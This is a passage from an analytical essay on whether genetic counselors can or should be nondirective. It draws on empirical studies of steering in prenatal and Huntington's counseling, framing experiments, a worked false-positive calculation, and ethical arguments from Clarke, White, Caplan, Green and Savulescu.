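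They had even more influence over abortion. At the time, Polish law allowed a woman to end a pregnancy if the fetus was likely to have a severe and irreversible impairment or an incurable, life-threatening disease. When the evidence came from a genetic test, a geneticist had to certify this, and the law did not define "severe". Chańska and Grunt-Mejer asked which of six conditions would justify a certificate.

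| Condition | What it involves | Geneticists who thought it sufficient (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards' syndrome | An extra chromosome 18; most affected babies die before birth or in their first year | 31 |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Progressive muscle wasting, almost always in boys | 24 |
| Down syndrome | An extra chromosome 21; intellectual disability of varying degree | 23 |
| Cystic fibrosis | Thick mucus that damages the lungs and digestion | 13 |
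| Achondroplasia | Short-limbed dwarfism, usually with normal intelligence | 9 |
| Klinefelter syndrome | An extra X chromosome in a boy; usually infertility, often few other symptoms | 1 |

The 35 geneticists split 23 to 12 on whether Down syndrome was severe enough, and those who had also trained in pediatrics were less likely to think it was. Only one said the pregnant woman's opinion should be enough to settle whether a condition was severe. More than half wanted a committee to decide.

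A geneticist who refuses to sign a certificate does more than steer the client. Stressing an option's drawbacks makes her less likely to choose it, but withholding the certificate takes the option away. The geneticist can do this and still give complete, balanced information and keep personal views private, which is how many of these respondents defined nondirectiveness. Nondirectiveness constrains what a counselor says, so it does little for a client whose counselor also controls which options she has.

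More experienced geneticists were more likely to treat the rule as absolute, and those in commercial clinics were more likely to allow exceptions. But the group had only 35 people, so a few different answers could have erased either pattern.

### A second amniocentesis in Cape Town

In *A balancing act*, Scott, Watermeyer and Wessels (2024) traced line by line how a counselor steered a client in conversation, which surveys can't show. The consultation was one of a larger set that they filmed at public clinics in Cape Town. The client was a 43-year-old health professional, twenty weeks pregnant, who had ended an earlier pregnancy after a test found Down syndrome. Her age alone gave this pregnancy a 1 in 50 chance of Down syndrome, so she had an amniocentesis, but the laboratory could not get a result from the sample. A detailed scan then found nothing unusual, and the counselor told her that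 the chance was now about 1 in 5,000. She could have a second amniocentesis, with a 1 in 500 risk of miscarriage.

So the risk of losing the pregnancy was ten times the chance that the fetus had Down syndrome. Any counselor would have to make sure the client understood this. But this counselor also called the chance of Down syndrome "very very very small". When the client said she felt more positive, the counselor told her she seemed a very positive person, then asked whether she still wanted the amniocentesis or would rather leave it.

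The client said she wanted the test. The counselor repeated her answer as a question, then asked again after she had explained her reasons. The counselor pointed out that the risk was now very low and asked whether that changed anything in her mind, and it did not. The counselor then asked her to imagine how she and her partner would feel if she were the one woman in five hundred who miscarried. In the published extracts, the client says four times that she will have the test.

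The client then asked what the counselor would do in her shoes. The counselor said that was very difficult to say without being in her shoes, and told her, "I think you can make this decision". The client was silent for two seconds. She eventually had the second amniocentesis.

The counselor never told the client to decline the test. In Michie's terms, "very very very small" is an evaluation and the remark about being a positive person is reinforcement, so a researcher who counted only advice about the decision would have classified this consultation as nondirective. Scott and colleagues argue that the counselor's persistence made the client doubt a decision she had already made, and that the counselor then left her to deal with that doubt alone. The client might have been better off with a counselor who said openly, "I wouldn't have it, because the test is riskier than what you're testing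 for," because she could at least have argued with that.

The counselor's questions can be read more charitably. When a client chooses the larger risk, a counselor has good reason to check that the client has understood the numbers, and Scott and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are part of ordinary practice. Some of their evidence is also thin, such as the disagreement they hear in the counselor's "mhmm". But the repetition makes the steering hard to deny, since a client who had turned down the test would probably not have had to say so four times. Still, this is one conversation, and the researchers chose it because it was tense, so it shows how steering can happen without a recommendation but not how often it does.

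### Questions that ask for proof

The counselors in the British Huntington's clinics mostly asked open questions and let patients talk. Doheny and colleagues focused on the 11 sessions held before the test. They found that even open questions put pressure on patients, because patients had to explain themselves in a way that would satisfy the counselor.

To explain this, they borrow an idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A healthy person who asks for the test implicitly guarantees that she will still be glad she took it if the result is bad. Since nobody can check a guarantee about the future, the counselor can only treat it as a kind of promise, which Doheny and colleagues call a vouch, and probe how firm it is. The patient has to answer because she can't get the test without the clinic's support.

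A patient called Susan, for example, had a full discussion at her first appointment and came back for the blood test. The counselor first checked that she was "still of the same mind". Susan said she was, but she had noticed a suggestion in the clinic's letter that she might put the test off because her mother had died the year before. They had never discussed this. The counselor explained that the thought had come up while writing the letter, and asked whether she wanted to think about it or not. The question was open and considerate, but it also gave Susan a reason to delay that she had not raised herself, at an appointment she had understood to be for going ahead with the test.

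Patients could give the same reason and get a different reception. Richard, who was in his forties, hoped that a bad result would push him to live life to the fullest, perhaps as a diving instructor. Kate, the minor, had said much the same, and both were told they could do that without a test. Richard then admitted that he was afraid of change and talked about turning up to work drunk after bad news. That ought to have weakened his case, but the counselor offered practical support and suggested that work might keep him from brooding. Doheny and colleagues point out that Richard had more experience of himself than Kate did. A counselor can reasonably be more careful with a teenager, but patients then face different standards of proof without being told what those standards are. Doheny and colleagues suggest that counselors could help by explaining what a convincing reason would look like.

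Counseling appointments also take patients' time and money. John told the clinic that he had lost £60 in a week by attending and that every penny counted. He had already decided that he probably had the variant, and he doubted that more talk would help. The counselor responded to his expectation of a bad result instead of the cost of attending. Each extra appointment makes testing more expensive for a patient like John, so the procedure discourages testing whatever the counselor says.

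Questions like these may not measure what counselors want to know. Doheny and colleagues cite earlier research on Huntington's clinics suggesting that patients recognize what counts as a good reason and shape their answers to fit. An articulate patient with shallow reasons might then do better than someone like Rebecca, who had thought about the test for six months but talked about it clumsily.

The questions still have a serious purpose, since nobody can unlearn a result and some people come because a relative wants them to. One counselor asked a patient called Harry, who had talked the test over with his friends, whether the decision felt like his own. The question was about other people's influence and did not favor either answer.

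If the clinics pushed patients at all, it was toward waiting, and this had little effect on the final decision, since 14 of the 15 took the test. But the people in this study had already come forward, so it can't show whether the prospect of several appointments keeps others away. The sample of counselors was also narrow. One geneticist led about half of the consultations, and all the practitioners were interested in the social side of genetics, so they were probably more reflective than most.

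### Open advice in China

Real genetic counseling consultations in China are often openly directive, according to one participant in a training course there. *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* reports on the two-day course, held for 59 clinicians in Shanghai in December 2016. The clinicians practiced on seven invented cases, with physicians from the course staff playing the patients. Medical anthropologists observed three of the sessions in full and interviewed the people involved. The participant said that doctors sometimes asked parents why they would want to raise a disabled child and told them, "Better not to do so."

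In another case, a doctor steered his patient, probably without noticing. The patient was a Muslim woman whose fetus had Wolf-Hirschhorn syndrome, a chromosome disorder that causes severe disability. The doctor assumed that her religion ruled out abortion, and said afterward that this had eased the pressure on him. He gave her the diagnosis and some comfort but little detail about the condition. She complained that he had never mentioned her faith, which she had wanted to discuss. He had guessed her decision and left out details that might have helped her make it. Even if he guessed right, she would have been less prepared for the child.

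Participants in the course felt that guidance was crucial to making a decision when they played the patient, but they were reluctant to give any when they played the doctor.

This is evidence that openly directive counseling happens in China, and it fits the 1990s international survey, but it can't show how common such advice is. The sessions were simulations, and the remark about disabled children was one clinician's description of ordinary practice. The participants had chosen to take a counseling course, so they may have been more critical of that practice than their colleagues.

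### Do clients choose differently?

Most of these studies don't follow clients after the session, or measure only their satisfaction. Where researchers did record what clients did afterward, the pressure often failed. The woman in Cape Town had her amniocentesis, and nearly all the Huntington's patients had their test. But these clients had already made up their minds before counseling. A counselor's influence should be greatest on clients who arrive undecided, or who have just learned of a condition they had never heard of.

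Klinefelter syndrome is a good example because few expectant parents know anything about it and its effects are often mild. In *Outcomes of pregnancies diagnosed with Klinefelter syndrome*, Marteau, Nippert and colleagues (2002) reviewed the case notes of 111 pregnancies in five European countries in which doctors diagnosed the syndrome between 1986 and 1997. Forty-nine of the women (44 percent) ended the pregnancy. The researchers tested whether the outcome depended on the mother's age, her social class, whether she had other children, how far along she was, the year, or the specialties of the professionals who counseled her before and after the diagnosis.

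Only the last of these, the specialties of those who counseled her after the diagnosis, made a significant difference. Women were more likely to continue if they saw only a genetics specialist at that stage (relative risk 2.42). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.14 to 5.92, so the real difference could be small or very large.

Marteau and colleagues leave open why women who saw only genetics specialists were more likely to continue their pregnancies. The specialists may have been neutral while the other professionals pushed women toward abortion. Or the specialists may have encouraged women to continue, as the German geneticists in the 1994 comparison said they did. They may also have known more about the condition and described it more accurately, which would be good counseling under any reading of the rule. Or women who were already inclined to continue may have been less likely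 to see anyone else. Even so, this is the strongest sign in these studies that the choice of counselor can affect whether a woman continues her pregnancy.

### Which way counselors push

These studies don't yield a single rate of steering because they measured different things. Michie's team counted remarks, Scott and colleagues listened for tone and repetition, and the surveys let each geneticist decide what "directive" meant. Twelve of the 35 Polish geneticists did not count giving a patient an overly pessimistic picture as directive, so they could do it regularly and still sincerely describe themselves as nondirective. The largest set of transcripts is also almost thirty years old, and the recent recordings cover only a handful of clients. Uniform neutrality is rare, even among counselors who want it, but it is much less certain how often counselors steer clients more than mildly.

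The studies show more clearly that counselors don't all lean the same way. Portuguese geneticists leaned toward ending affected pregnancies, as did the clinicians in the Chinese account, while German geneticists leaned toward continuing them. Some Polish geneticists would have withheld the certificate a woman needed for an abortion. The counselor in Cape Town argued against testing and the British clinics slowed it down, whereas some Polish geneticists thought directive advice was justified to get a patient tested early.

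The counselors' leanings seem to depend on local law and custom, what support disabled children can expect, and the counselor's own view of the risks. Someone who worries about eugenics would instead expect a consistent push toward fewer disabled children. But a lean that varies from one clinic to the next is harder for the client to detect than a uniform one, because she usually sees one counselor and has no way of knowing that another would have leaned the other way.

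## Can the information itself be neutral?

The information probably can't be completely neutral. A counselor with no opinion about what the client should do still has to decide whether to mention a test, which figure to give for a risk, and how to describe a condition the client may never have seen. Any of these choices can shift the client's decision, though some matter much more than others, and a counselor can correct for several of them.

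### Offering the test

The best-known argument against neutrality comes from Angus Clarke, the geneticist whose definition of nondirectiveness appeared earlier. Clarke (1991), in *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?*, argued that nondirectiveness in prenatal diagnosis is "inevitably a sham", however carefully the counselor speaks. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Health services offer the tests they think worth having, so a pregnant woman hears the offer of a test as a recommendation to take it.
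2. Doctors can't cure most of the conditions these tests find. Apart from preparing for the birth, the main thing a woman can do with a bad result is end the pregnancy, so recommending the test hints that she should.
3. The hint comes from the existence of the testing program, so nothing in the counselor's manner can remove it.

Wolff and Jung also recount Clarke's moral complaint that professionals, by calling themselves nondirective, could leave parents with the whole responsibility for a decision the professionals had set up. Clarke gave the example of a woman who ends her pregnancy after a test happens to reveal an unusual number of sex chromosomes. Doctors usually regard this as a successful diagnosis, but they might instead regard it as a catastrophe of their own making.

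There is decent evidence that offering a test in itself encourages some people to take it. Thornton, Hewison and colleagues (1995), in *A randomised trial of three methods of giving information about prenatal testing*, randomly assigned 1,691 pregnant women to the usual information or to an offer of extra nondirective information, either in a session with a midwife or in a class. With the usual information, 79 percent took a cystic fibrosis test. The trial's odds ratios imply that uptake was roughly 60 percent in each of the other groups, though the margins of error are wide. The researchers suspected that many women given only the usual information had simply gone along with the offer of a test.

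But the same trial suggests that the counselor's manner does matter, since one more conversation weakened the pull. Many women also decline the offer. Only 34 percent of those given the usual information accepted screening for Down syndrome, and extra information did not lower that figure. Testing does not always lead to abortion either. More than half of the women in the European Klinefelter study continued their pregnancies after the diagnosis. Clarke could reply that a woman may hear a recommendation in the offer and still reject it.

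Clarke and Carina Wallgren-Pettersson return to the question in *Ethics in genetic counselling* (2018), where they compare routine screening to a conveyor belt. They say staff may have to work hard to show women that there is a decision to make before screening begins. They also point out that a safer test can be harder to refuse. Women who would rather not know have been able to decline an invasive test by citing the risk of miscarriage. A blood test removes that reason, although nobody knows how many women relied on it.

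The usual reply to Clarke is that services can change the message. *Qualifying choice*, a paper on the scope of prenatal screening, reports that international guidelines ask health services to tell couples they may freely decline, both in the consulting room and in policies and educational materials. Anyone who makes this reply concedes that institutions send their own messages, which a counselor can't fully control.

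### "99 percent accurate" and "one chance in two"

Suppose a prenatal blood test screens for a condition that affects 1 fetus in 1,000. Its sensitivity is 99 percent, so it flags 99 of every 100 affected fetuses. Its specificity is 99.9 percent, so it clears 999 of every 1,000 unaffected ones. In 100,000 pregnancies, the results would look like this:

| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
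| Positive result | 99 | 100 | 199 |
| Negative result | 1 | 99,800 | 99,801 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 199 women with a positive result, only 99 are carrying an affected fetus. The same sum in probabilities is:

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.498

So a positive result is right about half the time. Unaffected fetuses outnumber affected ones by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces about as many false positives as there are true cases.

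"99 percent accurate" is a true description of this test's sensitivity. But a woman with a positive result wants to know how likely her fetus is to have the condition, and that chance is one in two. If she hears only the first figure, she may think the diagnosis is almost certain and see no point in a diagnostic test. If she hears only the second, she may think the test is no better than tossing a coin, although the result has raised the chance that the fetus has the condition about five-hundredfold.

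A counselor can fix this by answering the question the woman is really asking and explaining how the two figures relate. Wording the answer is harder. "There's a one in two chance the baby has it" and "there's a one in two chance the baby doesn't" contain the same information, but the counselor has to say one of them first.

The answer also depends on who takes the test. If the condition affected 1 fetus in 100, a positive result from the same test would be right about 91 percent of the time. For real tests, *Ethics in genetic counselling* puts the figure for Down syndrome at about 80 percent for women at standard risk and at least 90 percent for women whom an earlier screen picked out. The figure is usually lower for the extra conditions that companies add to their tests largely for marketing reasons.

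### Wording the choice

People also react to how a number is expressed. *Decision-making at the limit of viability*, an Austrian study of care for extremely premature babies, cites evidence that patients tend to accept a procedure when they hear that 24 in 100 patients die, but to refuse one with half the death rate when they hear that 120 in 1,000 die.

Dwyer, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Framing Effects on Decision-Making for Diagnostic Genetic Testing*, varied the wording of the choice itself. They recruited 1,012 adults online and asked them to imagine facing either hereditary breast and ovarian cancer or a rare hormonal disorder. Everyone given the same scenario read the same balanced information, with the options side by side. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of six wordings of the choice.

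| Wording of the decision | Share choosing the genetic test |
|---|---|
| Plain choice between standard tests with or without a DNA test | 79% |
| Opt-in | 83% |
| Stress on early or late detection | 86% |
| Opt-out | 87% |
| Stress on being able to inform relatives at risk | 90% |
| Stress on what most people do | 91% |

The increases over the plain choice for opt-in and early detection were small enough to be due to chance. The largest increase came from telling people what most others do. *Ethics in genetic counselling* warns clinic staff to be careful with phrases such as "Most people do this" because women may hear them as instructions. According to *'It's a nightmare'*, a study of consent to genome-wide sequencing in children, parents often asked professionals in Germany and Switzerland "What would you do?", and some responded by telling them what other parents had chosen. This could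 easily influence parents as much as giving an opinion, though it may feel more restrained.

Satisfaction and regret were about the same under all six wordings. The choice was hypothetical, though, and most participants wanted the test whatever the wording. Dwyer and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which framing did not significantly affect people's intention to have carrier screening before pregnancy.

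The plain wording produced the fewest takers, and it is the closest to what counselors aim for. But the experiment can't show that 79 percent is the neutral figure and the rest are distortions, because there is no way to test what people would have chosen under no wording at all.

### Choosing what to dwell on

Counselors also have to leave things out. Wolff and Jung call "exhaustive" information an illusion and cite a survey in which counselor and client each knew what the other wanted to discuss in only 26 percent of cases. So counselors often choose topics without knowing which ones matter to the client.

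Even a single figure can involve this kind of choice. When a new mutation has caused a child's serious condition, British clinics generally tell the parents that the risk for another child is 1 to 2 percent, which is a population average. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* reports that about two thirds of couples have a risk below 0.1 percent, while in about a tenth of families one parent carries the mutation in some cells and the risk can be as high as 50 percent. The average is accurate but describes very few of the couples who hear it, some of whom may give up on having more children. A new method can give many couples a much better estimate, but it usually has to establish which parent the mutation came from. Several of the professionals interviewed worried that finding this out would cause guilt or blame.

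After giving the facts, a counselor may ask what they would mean to the client. Two experiments suggest that these questions can also influence the client's decision. Wroe and Salkovskis (2000), in *The effects of "non-directive" questioning on an anticipated decision*, gave 120 adults standard information about a predictive test for heart disease. They asked one group to consider how the advantages applied to them, another to consider the disadvantages, and a third to think about something irrelevant. No group received advice or new facts about the test. People who considered the advantages became more likely to say they would take the test, and those who considered the disadvantages became less likely.

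Wroe, Salkovskis and Rimes (2000), in *The effect of nondirective questioning on women's decisions*, tried this with 90 women who were actually offered bone density screening. The questions again changed how likely the women said they were to have the scan, and those ratings were associated with whether they later had it.

These results are awkward for the supportive reading of nondirectiveness, which recommends asking clients what a fact would mean to them. A counselor who discusses the benefits with a client but runs out of time for the drawbacks has steered her. But the researchers deliberately made the questions one-sided, and a careful counselor would try to cover both sides. People may also have firmer views about a pregnancy than about a bone scan, which is a much smaller matter.

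### Describing life with a disability

Expectant parents often know little about the condition a test has found, so they may rely mostly on the professional's description. Disability-rights critics argue that these descriptions favor termination. Houtz and Mueller trace the argument to Adrienne Asch, a social psychologist and bioethicist who had been blind since infancy, and to an influential 1999 article she wrote with Erik Parens.

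The article distinguished a moral objection from a factual one. Some critics think it wrong to end a pregnancy because of a disability, either because parents should accept their children unconditionally or because the practice expresses a low opinion of disabled people's lives. The factual objection is that parents often decide on the basis of misinformation. Asch supported the right to abortion but wanted parents to know what they were deciding about. Asch wrote that when professionals described life with a disability at all, the description was usually "filled with gloom and tragedy".

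The factual objection has good support. In a 2021 survey of 714 American physicians, 82 percent said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Disabled people generally rate their own quality of life as good or excellent, about the same as other people's or only slightly lower. In another study, parents of children with Down syndrome recalled that 61 percent of the obstetric specialists who gave them the prenatal diagnosis had presented it as bad news, for instance by saying "I'm sorry". Those doctors were also less likely to tell them about support, services and how people with the condition live. Abby Lippman and Benjamin Wilfond called such accounts "twice-told tales", because parents hear one description of a condition during pregnancy and a different one after the birth.

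Some of this evidence is biased in the other direction. That study included only parents who had the child, so it left out people who ended the pregnancy and may have wanted a franker account of the difficulties. Life satisfaction surveys also tend to miss people too severely impaired to answer. Disabled people disagree among themselves, and some studies have found that they generally support prenatal diagnosis.

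In 2008 the United States passed the Prenatally and Postnatally Diagnosed Conditions Awareness Act, which was meant to get accurate information to parents at the time of diagnosis. It had little effect because it lacked funding and enforcement, and many states then passed their own laws, which differ considerably. The National Society of Genetic Counselors published advice in 2011 on how to communicate a diagnosis of Down syndrome. Judging by what parents later remembered, counselors covered slightly less than half of the recommended topics. Parents who remembered more of the topics looked back on the session more favorably.

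Standards like these have to specify even basic nouns. ARC's *Parent Centred Guidelines* (2024), written for prenatal diagnosis in England, use "parents" and "baby" because most people in that situation do, but acknowledge that these words will not feel right to everyone. Using "fetus" instead would be no more neutral to a woman who has already chosen a name.

Counselors accept much of the criticism, and Houtz and Mueller, who teach and study the subject, make it themselves. In the profession's defense, they note that counselors train specifically to give balanced information in sensitive language, and that patients understand prenatal screening better after counseling. A more skeptical reply is that balance is impossible. *Ethics in genetic counselling* points out that Down syndrome can bring grave medical problems and sometimes severe cognitive disability, while many people with it live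 fulfilling lives and enrich the lives of those around them. There may be no common scale for weighing these facts, and so no midpoint for a counselor to find. Giving each side ten minutes would be fair in one sense, but it would not make the description neutral, even if a law required it.

### Tone, silence and what clients hear

Clients listen for an opinion even when the counselor is trying not to give one. Geneticists told Eichinger and colleagues that a view can show in facial expression and gesture as well as in the choice of facts. Saying "I'm sorry" to a client who is crying is kind, but a counselor who says it before the client has reacted is telling her how she ought to feel.

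Saying less doesn't solve the problem. Eichinger and colleagues quote a warning that a counselor who confuses nondirectiveness with neutrality can seem detached and indifferent to the patient. If the counselor refuses to answer "What would you do?", the client may also think the counselor disapproves but finds it too awkward to say so. If the counselor never mentions continuing the pregnancy, the client may conclude that nobody chooses to continue.

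Professionals can misjudge how they come across. *Decision-making at the limit of viability* cites interviews with mothers and counselors about whether to resuscitate extremely premature babies. Most of the counselors believed they had offered a choice, but the mothers felt directed. Decisions in neonatal care are more urgent than in most genetics clinics, so the gap may be smaller in genetic counseling. Counselors still have reason to ask clients what they took away from the conversation, because clients may feel directed even when the counselor meant to offer a choice.

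### Is imperfect neutrality worth aiming for?

Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, it doesn't follow that counselors should stop trying to be neutral. No doctor can diagnose every patient correctly, but that isn't a reason to stop caring about accuracy. Giving up on neutrality would make sense only if every way of presenting a choice steered people equally, or if trying to be neutral did more harm than good.

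The experiments show that some presentations steer people more than others. Uptake ranged from 79 to 91 percent across Dwyer's wordings, and Thornton's extra sessions moved some women away from a test they might otherwise have accepted out of compliance. Many people also resist steering. *How to Best Convey Information About Intensive/Comfort Care*, an experiment on decisions about extremely premature babies, found that 85 percent of participants initially preferred intensive care and kept to that choice whatever the researchers showed them. Another 8 percent switched to comfort care after reading detailed descriptions. The remaining 7 percent or so preferred comfort care from the start, and the framing affected them. A counselor's choice of words probably matters most to a minority of clients, but the counselor can't easily tell in advance who they are.

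The practical remedy is to show the client several frames, which makes her less dependent on any one of them. A counselor can give a risk as both a percentage and a proportion, as the World Health Organization recommends, and can state both the chance that the fetus has the condition and the chance that it doesn't. The counselor can ask how the client would feel about a bad result and how she would feel about never knowing. For Down syndrome, the counselor can describe the heart defects and also put the parents in touch with a family. These steps don't remove every influence, because something still has to come first, and too many versions of the same number can confuse people. The wording of the decision still affected Dwyer's participants, even though they saw balanced information side by side.

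The claim that the ideal does harm is harder to answer and closer to what Clarke meant. Counselors and clients who believe that the information is neutral have no reason to look for its slant or ask about it. Since some influence is unavoidable, Wolff and Jung recommend that counselors ask themselves what kind they are exerting and why, and check how the client responds.

A counselor can frame the information in more than one way and tell the client that every description has some slant while still being nondirective. But this does little to address Clarke's point that the health service has already chosen which tests to offer. Even if a counselor tells a woman that she is free to refuse a test, the people who run the program still have to justify offering it.

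## Does strict neutrality abandon the client?

Critics have long complained that some genetic counselors try so hard not to influence their clients that they fail to help them. A couple given only the facts may have just a few days to decide, no experience of the condition, and nobody else to ask.

The critics disagree about what such a couple is missing. Some think it is skilled counseling. Others want the counselor to check the couple's reasoning, or to say openly that some choices are worse than others. Clients raise the issue most directly when they ask, "What would you do if you were me?" An experiment on possible replies to that question provides some of the best evidence in the dispute.

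### Kessler on avoiding the work

Seymour Kessler, the psychologist who distinguished the teaching and counseling models, argued in a 1997 article on nondirectiveness that it can excuse a lack of counseling skill. A counselor has to notice what a client is afraid of, ask about it, and help her feel able to cope with whatever she learns. This is difficult, and many genetic counselors have had much less training in it than in genetics. If nondirectiveness means saying nothing that could influence the client, they have a respectable reason not to try. They can give her the facts, politely refuse to discuss her decision, and describe the refusal as respect for her.

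As Scott and colleagues summarize Kessler's view, nondirectiveness is more than the absence of persuasion, because staying neutral while engaging with a client takes counseling skill. Kessler did not conclude that counselors should give advice. Like a counselor who says nothing, one who simply tells a client to have the test has skipped the work of finding out what is troubling her.

In another paper, Kessler discussed two common excuses for not counseling, that it might do harm and that there is no time for it. He suspected that these excuses came from countertransference, in which a therapist's own feelings interfere with treatment. He wanted every session to include kindness and some effort to raise the client's self-esteem.

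This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns motives. *Genetic counselor and proxy patient perceptions of genetic counselor responses* (Greve, Veach and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier survey in which counselors explained why they would not answer a pregnant client's personal questions. Several of their reasons concerned the client, such as keeping the focus on her and supporting her, but they also mentioned their own privacy. Lack of time can be an obstacle too. *Personal values, professional responsibilities and non-invasive prenatal testing* (Warton and Vears, 2026) reports that many public genetics services in Australia lack the resources to counsel women routinely before prenatal blood screening.

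Kessler's remedy also risks putting pressure on the client. The Cape Town counselor's remark that her client was a very positive person was kind, but it was also part of the pressure to refuse the test.

### White on unexamined decisions

The ethicist Mary White argued that counselors had misunderstood the autonomy they were trying to protect. White's *"Respect for Autonomy" in Genetic Counseling* (1997) can be set out in four steps:

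1. Counselors ought to respect their clients' autonomy.
2. They usually take this to mean that clients have a right to decide without interference, so they keep their own part in the decision small.
3. Clients can misunderstand the facts or reason badly even when nobody interferes.
4. So a counselor can honor the right to non-interference and still let a client make a decision that does not serve the client's own values.

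Suppose two carriers of cystic fibrosis already have one affected child. They decide against testing the next pregnancy because they think "one in four" means their next three children will be healthy. A counselor who gave them the correct figure and said nothing more has not interfered with their decision. But the couple have misunderstood the risk, and a single question might have revealed their mistake.

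White's alternative is to treat autonomy as a capacity that may need help, and to give clients a right to the best decision-making process the counselor can provide. Counselor and client would discuss the decision until the client's values and goals were consistent with each other. The counselor still would not prescribe an answer, but would be responsible for making sure the client had thought carefully.

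The third step has some experimental support from Thornton's trial, in which fewer women took a cystic fibrosis test after an offer of extra information. But the trial didn't test White's kind of dialogue, so it can't show that such dialogue would improve decisions.

Some counselors already work much as White recommends. Warton and Vears interviewed 23 Australian genetic counselors, some of whom thought they had a duty to challenge clients. One became more involved when clients made choices that conflicted with the values they had expressed. Another accepted that a counselor might not be the client's "favourite person at the end of the conversation" if the client had considered something new.

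The main difficulty is knowing when the counselor should stop. A client could always think more carefully, so a right to the best possible process can turn into an obligation to satisfy the counselor. The geneticist who wanted Rebecca to have more counseling before her Huntington's test could have cited White in support. The Cape Town counselor could have done the same for each of her questions, although together the questions pushed the client toward refusing the test. A more modest version of the proposal would avoid much of this by having the counselor check that the client understood the facts, point out any apparent conflict with the client's values, and then accept the client's answer.

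### Caplan on neutrality as a moral position

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist then at the University of Minnesota, disputed the claim that counselors were neutral at all. Green (1997) quotes his list of the hallmarks of the neutral stance in *Parental Autonomy and the Obligation Not to Harm One's Child Genetically*. According to that stance, counselors should serve everyone who asks, present findings and options in a balanced way, answer all questions, and protect privacy regardless of what society needs.

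These are moral commitments, and some of them are controversial. Suppose a man with Huntington's disease does not want his sister to know that she is at risk. A counselor who keeps his secret may be right to do so, but is making a moral decision to put his privacy before his sister's chance to find out. McManus (1994), in a review of *Prescribing Our Future*, the collection that includes Caplan's essay, notes that geneticists in an international survey found this kind of case among the hardest they faced.

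Caplan also cited California, which offered every pregnant woman a blood test that could detect neural tube defects such as spina bifida. The state hoped that some women with affected fetuses would end their pregnancies and save it the cost of care. Clarke had argued that offering a test implies a recommendation to take it. Caplan's example shows that a health service may also have an interest in what happens after the test. Caplan concluded that the field should abandon its "pretense of moral neutrality".

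But neutrality can be a moral position without being a bad one. A judge's impartiality is a moral position too, and a counselor can admit to having values and still defend nondirectiveness on moral grounds. To show that the rule is sometimes wrong, critics need cases in which a client's choice harms someone and the counselor ought to say so.

Green looks for such cases in reproduction, where it is unclear who the victim would be. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit have pointed out that a child born with a genetic condition is often no worse off for the parents' choice, because a different choice would have meant a different child or none. So it seems the parents have not harmed the child. Green thinks this makes the wrong comparison. People planning a family imagine a child about as healthy as other children, and the child will later compare itself with its peers. Green therefore argues that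 parents generally have an obligation not to knowingly or carelessly have a child whose health is likely to cause it significantly more suffering or disability than its peers experience. Other considerations can outweigh this obligation, including the parents' religious beliefs and their right to make their own reproductive decisions.

Green applies this to some unusual requests. In one hypothetical case, a deaf couple want to test a fetus so that they can end the pregnancy if the child would hear. In a real case, a couple with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, asked about a test that would let them have only short-statured children. They also wanted to avoid having a child with two copies of the variant, which is fatal in infancy. In both cases Green would let the parents look for a willing professional and let professionals refuse.

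Green is less tolerant of a third request, made to the Hungarian geneticist Andrew Czeizel. A woman had two children with celiac disease, which made them ill if they ate gluten. She wanted a third child with the disease so that she wouldn't have to cook separate meals. Czeizel had no test that could have helped her, but Green regards her request as a reasonably clear case of parental choice going too far.

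Even so, Green wants to keep nondirective counseling, because it makes people trust counselors and use their services. Counselors should become more directive only if this would do real good and other measures, such as public education, had failed. Services can also refuse to help with a harmful plan without telling clients what to want. Refusing still gives services power over clients, because it can take away their options, as it did when Polish geneticists withheld abortion certificates. But because services have this option, Caplan's argument supports limiting what clinics will do more than it supports giving more advice.

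An exception for harmful choices is also easy to stretch. A geneticist told Eichinger and colleagues that the time to stop being nondirective was when he or she considered an abortion ethically unjustified. Others in the study steered parents toward considering the long-term difficulties of having another affected child. Presumably all of them thought they were preventing harm, but they pushed in different directions.

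### Savulescu on better and worse choices

The philosopher Julian Savulescu makes a stronger claim, which does not depend on anyone being harmed. In the 1990s he proposed "rational non-interventional paternalism," in which the doctor forms a view about what would be best for the patient, argues for it, and leaves the decision to the patient. In 2001 he extended this idea to reproduction with the principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one whose life they expect to go best. He thinks others may try to persuade parents with reasons but may not coerce them.

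*Reasons and Reproduction* (McMahan and Savulescu, 2023) gives an example that makes this look less extreme. The Zika virus can damage a fetus's brain, and during the 2015–2016 epidemic Public Health England advised people returning from affected areas to wait three months before conceiving. A couple who waited would have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If they didn't wait, and their child had a disability but a life worth living, that child would not be worse off, because it would never have existed if they had waited. Yet the advice seems sound. If it is, one reproductive choice can be better than another even when the worse choice leaves nobody worse off, and a public body can say so without forcing anyone.

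McMahan and Savulescu consider such reasons weaker than reasons not to make a particular person worse off. They think that, if deafness is a disadvantage, selecting a deaf embryo could be a "victimless wrong" that should remain legal, while deafening a hearing infant should be illegal.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, argues that Savulescu confuses having a reason with having an obligation. Parents have some reason to want the best for their children, but even excellent parents don't do everything that would benefit their children. Sparrow adds that philosophers are far from agreeing on what the best human life is. The first objection matters in the clinic because a frightened couple may mistake a counselor's modest claim that there is a reason to have a test for the stronger claim that they ought to have it.

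In *Existential autonomy*, the anesthetist H. Madder accepts that doctors should say which course they think is medically best, but argues that patients must make their own choices to be fully autonomous, so doctors should help with the choice without making it. This division works well enough for many operations. It is less useful to a couple deciding whether to raise a child with Down syndrome, because there is no medically best course to recommend. The Zika advice was unusually easy to justify, since most couples can wait three months without much difficulty and nearly all would prefer to avoid the damage. Whether to end a wanted pregnancy is a much harder question, and people disagree about it more deeply.

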